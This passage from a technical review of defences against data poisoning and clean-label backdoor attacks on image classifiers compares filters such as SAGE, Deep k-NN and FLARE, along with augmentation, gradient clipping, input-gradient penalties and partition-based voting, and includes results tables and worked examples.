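| SAGE | 496, 832 | 0% | 480, 897 | 5% |
| Deep k-NN | 176, 363 | 0% | 39, 225 | 10% |
| Meta-Sift | 84, 1,000 | 35% | 51, 1,000 | 40% |
| EPIC | 481, 9,237 | 15% | 60, 20,174 | 5% |

Each success rate comes from 20 trials, so a difference of 5 points is one trial. The comparison with Meta-Sift is somewhat unfair, because the experimenters reversed its purpose by discarding the 1,000 images it ranked lowest.

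The number of poisons found doesn't explain all the results. Deep k-NN missed more than 90 per cent of the gradient-matching poisons, yet the attack nearly always failed. EPIC removed 40 per cent of the training set but only 60 of those poisons, while removing the same number of examples at random would have caught about 200. Either the few poisons EPIC removed were the important ones, or training on so much less data disrupted the attack.

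With gradient matching, the networks trained after SAGE lost about 5 percentage points of accuracy. The deletions probably did not cause this loss, because networks trained after Deep k-NN lost about as much, although it removed only about 200 images. In transfer learning, the loss was 0.3 to 2 points.

On Tiny ImageNet, SAGE found 126 of 250 Bullseye Polytope poisons. The attack then succeeded in two of 20 trials instead of six.

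### Results on backdoors

SAGE was less effective against the four clean-label backdoors. The next table gives the share of triggered images that received the desired class. SPECTRE refines spectral signatures by estimating the normal variation of each class and rescaling the features so that unusual directions stand out. FLARE examines activations from every hidden layer instead of only the last.

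| Attack | No defence | SAGE | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 13.1% | 4.3% | 12.4% | 4.5% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 27.2% | 89.2% | 89.6% | 7.0% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 46.2% | 93.8% | 56.1% | 10.2% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 34.0% | 93.8% | 76.1% | 7.2% |
| *Accuracy on clean images* | 94.5–95.2% | 92.8–94.9% | 90.2–94.7% | 90.5–94.3% | 45.9–55.1% |

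FLARE stopped most of the attacks but removed so much data that the models were useless. SAGE kept the models accurate, but attacks still succeeded with 13 to 46 per cent of triggered images, so an attacker might try several.

The main practical difficulty is finding the two confirmed poisons. If 1 per cent of the images are poisons, an expert who recognises every poison must inspect about 200 randomly chosen images on average to find two. At the professional annotators' detection rate, it would take about 1,400. If the dataset contains only 50 poisons in 50,000 images, these figures are ten times as high. SAGE is therefore most useful after an incident, when investigators have already traced an error to some of the training data.

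The method also removed more clean images, roughly 1,500 to 2,200 instead of about 200, when the researchers drew the verified clean images at random rather than evenly from all classes. They did not test the method with a poison among the clean references, on anything other than ordinary photographs, or against attackers who know about the defence. They acknowledge that more varied poisons could undermine the method's central assumption that unknown poisons resemble the confirmed ones.

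### Which features to use for a filter

*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) showed that the choice of feature space can matter more than the choice of test. It used FLIP, a backdoor attack that changes labels but not the training images, so FLIP is not a clean-label attack and involves no feature collision. Changing 3 per cent of the CIFAR-10 labels made a network classify 99.7 per cent of triggered trucks as deer.

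Dey and Islam varied only the source of the features in a neighbour test similar to Deep k-NN. They measured detection by the probability that a random poison receives a more suspicious score than a random clean image, where 0.5 is no better than chance. In a dog-to-cat attack, the test scored 0.546 with features from a network trained on the poisoned labels; 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image encoder trained without labels; and 0.995 with features from the original network trained on clean labels.

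Training on a wrong label changes a model's features until the label fits, so Dey and Islam advise owners to check labels in a feature space that wasn't trained on them. They note that DINOv2 was trained on web images resembling those in CIFAR-10, so it may be less helpful for medical scans or satellite images.

This advice needs adjusting for collision poisons. Any good encoder places a mislabelled dog near other dogs, but a collision poison lies among the wrong neighbours only in some feature spaces. In the earlier two-pixel example, the poison collided with the airplane in the surrogate's feature space but lay nearer the frogs in the victim's, where a neighbour test would keep it. An owner who builds on a frozen extractor should therefore run Deep k-NN in that extractor's feature space, where a collision would do harm.

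The advice doesn't apply to filters that ignore labels. Within the poisoned class, activation clustering scored 0.903 with features from the poisoned model but 0.122 with features from DINOv2. The poisoned model's features grouped the poisons together because it had learned the trigger, which DINOv2 had not.

### Judging a filter by the retrained model

A better detection score does not guarantee a safer model. In the same attack on dogs, Dey and Islam compared Confident Learning, an established method for finding label errors, with their own test, which checks whether an image is closer to the average features of another class than to those of its own. Confident Learning had the slightly higher detection score, 0.959 against 0.951. But when they removed the same number of images with each method and retrained the model, the attack succeeded 67.3 per cent of the time with Confident Learning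 and 25.7 per cent with their own test. The detection score depends on the ranking of all 50,000 images, but the owner removes only the highest-ranked ones.

Defences also differ in how many images they delete before retraining. Against the attack on trucks, SPECTRE deleted 10,000 images and reduced the success rate to 1 per cent. The class-average test deleted 2,981 and reduced it to 0.2 per cent. The model's accuracy also rose from 89.5 to 92.2 per cent after the class-average test, because most of the wrong labels were gone. Activation clustering would have deleted 8,630 clean images to catch 90 per cent of the poisons in that attack, and spectral signatures would have deleted 11,145.

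The most accurate test was also the easiest to evade. When an attacker chose which labels to change with that test in mind, it found 1.4 per cent of the changes, while the cruder neighbour test found 58.5 per cent. An owner should therefore repeat the evaluation with an attacker who knows the defence.

### Augmentation, clipping and adversarial training

An owner can try to make training less sensitive to the poisons without finding them. The method that takes the least extra work is augmentation, which randomly crops, flips or otherwise changes each image during training. The attacker computed the collision for particular pixels, so these changes may break it. Stronger forms of augmentation blend two images and their labels, or paste part of one image into another, so that a poison rarely appears on its own.

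Blending a poison with another image also weakens the attacker's pixel changes. In tests by Aghakhani and colleagues, reducing the limit on pixel changes from about 8 levels to 2.5 cut Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 33 to 4.5 per cent. These figures only suggest that blending might help, because it changes much more than the size of the attacker's alterations.

Random crops and flips usually improve accuracy, so the owner loses nothing by using them, but they are weak protection by themselves. The attack by Geiping and colleagues regained most of its effectiveness once its search included the same kinds of changes. The four backdoors in the *SAGE* experiments also succeeded at least 89 per cent of the time on networks trained with random crops and flips. An owner who relies on stronger augmentation should test it against an attack designed to overcome it.

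Gradient clipping with noise limits how much any one example can influence training. If $g_i$ is the gradient of example $i$ in a batch of $B$ examples, the owner shortens every gradient longer than $C$ and adds random noise $\xi$:

$$\frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \cdot \min\!\Big(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\Big) + \xi\right).$$

If a batch contains 127 clean examples with gradients of length 1 and a poison with a gradient of length 20, the poison accounts for 14 per cent of the total length. Clipping each gradient to a maximum length of $C = 1$ reduces that share to 0.8 per cent. But clipping has no effect on poisons whose gradients are already short, and 50 short gradients pointing in the same direction can still add up.

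The noise can provide a guarantee known as differential privacy. In its simplest form, adding one example multiplies the probability of any training outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, where a smaller $\varepsilon$ requires more noise. Adding $m$ poisons therefore multiplies it by at most $e^{m\varepsilon}$. If a clean model would misclassify the target with a probability of 1 per cent and $\varepsilon = 1$, three poisons can raise this to at most 20 per cent. With five poisons the bound exceeds 100 per cent, so it provides no guarantee. Protection against 50 poisons would need a much smaller $\varepsilon$, and the noise required would usually make the model far less accurate, because it also makes it harder to learn from rare but genuine examples.

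In adversarial training on simulated poisons, the model's owner repeatedly crafts poisons against temporary targets during training and teaches the network to classify those targets correctly despite the poisons. This makes training much slower, and the network learns to resist only attacks similar to the simulated ones. Granziol lists several studies of adversarial training against poisoning, including a 2021 study by Geiping and colleagues, and notes that they test the defence without analysing how it changes the model's sensitivity to its inputs.

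Peri and colleagues tested a simpler version that trained the extractor to withstand images altered at test time, without using simulated poisons. This still stopped 98.6 per cent of Convex Polytope attacks, probably because adversarial training reduces the sensitivities that a collision exploits. In the two-pixel example, if training lowered the second pixel's weight from 10 to 1, the attacker would have to change that pixel ten times as much to move the features the same distance. However, average test accuracy fell from 94 to 85 per cent, while Deep k-NN stopped every attack in the same experiment with 93.9 per cent accuracy.

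### The trade-off between safety and accuracy

In February 2026, Granziol analysed a related defence that penalises sensitivity to the input directly. The owner minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}\big] + \frac{\kappa}{2}\, \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}\big\|^2 ,$$

where the second term measures how strongly small changes to an image affect its loss, and $\kappa$ sets the size of the penalty. Granziol proves that, in kernel ridge regression, a larger penalty always makes the model fit its training data less closely.

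The trade-off follows from the earlier formula for the effect of $m$ near-identical poisons, which contains the factor $m/(n\lambda + m)$. For a linear model, the penalty acts like a larger $\lambda$. If there are 500 poisons and $n\lambda$ rises from 100 to 1,000, the factor falls from 0.83 to 0.33, so the poisons lose more than half of their influence. But 500 genuine images of an unusual kind of airplane would lose just as much, because the factor depends on the size of the group and not on whether its examples are honest. For a group of 5,000, the factor would fall only from 0.98 to 0.83.

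For nonlinear models, Granziol argues that the penalty increases $\ell$, the distance over which similarity fades, and that this makes it harder for poisons to act as near-clones of the triggered input. This seems backwards, because two points at a fixed distance become more similar as $\ell$ grows, which should make the near-clone condition easier to meet.

The experiments used backdoors with wrong labels, not collisions. These results come from a 110-layer network trained with augmentation and with 2 per cent of the data poisoned:

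| Penalty $\kappa$ | 90 epochs: accuracy, attack success | 450 epochs: accuracy, attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.9%, 82.1% | 84.2%, 88.2% |
| 30,000 | 79.2%, 72.0% | 82.3%, 82.0% |
| 100,000 | 75.2%, 6.6% | 79.1%, 70.7% |

The strongest penalty almost eliminated the attack after 90 epochs, but after 450 epochs the attack succeeded 70.7 per cent of the time. This contradicts Granziol's claim that combining the penalty with augmentation produces networks that are "immune to data poisoning". Longer training also barely improved the trade-off between accuracy and resistance to the attack. At about 79 per cent accuracy, the attack's success rate was 72.0 per cent after 90 epochs and 70.7 per cent after 450.

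Granziol concludes that no defence can eliminate poisoning without reducing what a model can express, but the proof covers only one penalty. Filtering doesn't have to involve the same trade-off. When Dey and Islam removed the changed labels in the attack on trucks, the model became safer and more accurate.

### Voting among models trained on separate data

All of the defences so far could fail against a better attack. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) provides a guarantee that holds however the attacker makes the poisons. The owner divides the training data into $k$ separate parts, trains one model on each and takes a vote among their predictions. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part based only on its content and label, so adding an example cannot move the others.

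A poison then reaches exactly one model. In the worst case, that model switches its vote from "airplane" to "frog", which lowers the count for "airplane" by one and raises the count for "frog" by one. The gap between them shrinks by two. If $n_1$ models vote for the winning class and $n_2$ for the runner-up, $m$ added poisons cannot change the result as long as

$$2m < n_1 - n_2 .$$

Suppose 160 of 250 models vote "airplane" and 60 vote "frog". After 49 poisons, the count is at worst 111 to 109, and "airplane" still wins. After 50, it could be 110 to 110, and the outcome would depend on the rule for ties. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) describes a rule that picks the lower-numbered class. Replacing a clean image with a poison counts as two additions, because it can affect both the model that lost the image and the model that gained the poison.

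The guarantee also covers backdoors, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states that the trigger must not already fool models trained on clean data. A patch large enough to hide the object could violate this condition.

Levine and Feizi could guarantee the result for at least half of the test images against more than 500 added poisons on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but only nine on CIFAR-10. Much of this difference comes from how many images a model needs to learn each task. Withstanding 500 poisons takes at least 1,000 models, even if their vote is unanimous. MNIST has 60,000 training images, which leaves at most 60 per model. This may be enough to learn digits, but the same split of CIFAR-10 would leave 50 images per model, from which a network would learn very little. Withstanding nine poisons takes at least 18 models, each trained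 on at most about 2,800 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images.

The loss of accuracy therefore depends on how much data a model needs. If a model needs $n$ examples to perform well, a dataset of $N$ examples can support about $N/n$ such models, and the number of poisons they can withstand grows in proportion to $N/n$. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* argues that, if its conjecture is correct and the models learn as efficiently as possible, no defence can beat this by more than a constant factor.

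*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets a somewhat stronger guarantee by training several models on each part of the data. One poison then affects more models, but there are also more models in total. Two poisons may affect some of the same models, so together they can change fewer votes than if they affected entirely different models.

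Partitioning may suit frozen extractors particularly well, because a last layer needs far fewer examples than a whole network. In the dog-and-fish experiment, one poison among 1,800 images caused an error every time. An owner could instead train nine last layers on 200 images each. If all nine classified the target correctly without poisoning, any four added poisons would leave at least five correct votes, so an attacker would need to poison at least five parts. The owner would still run the large extractor only once per image.
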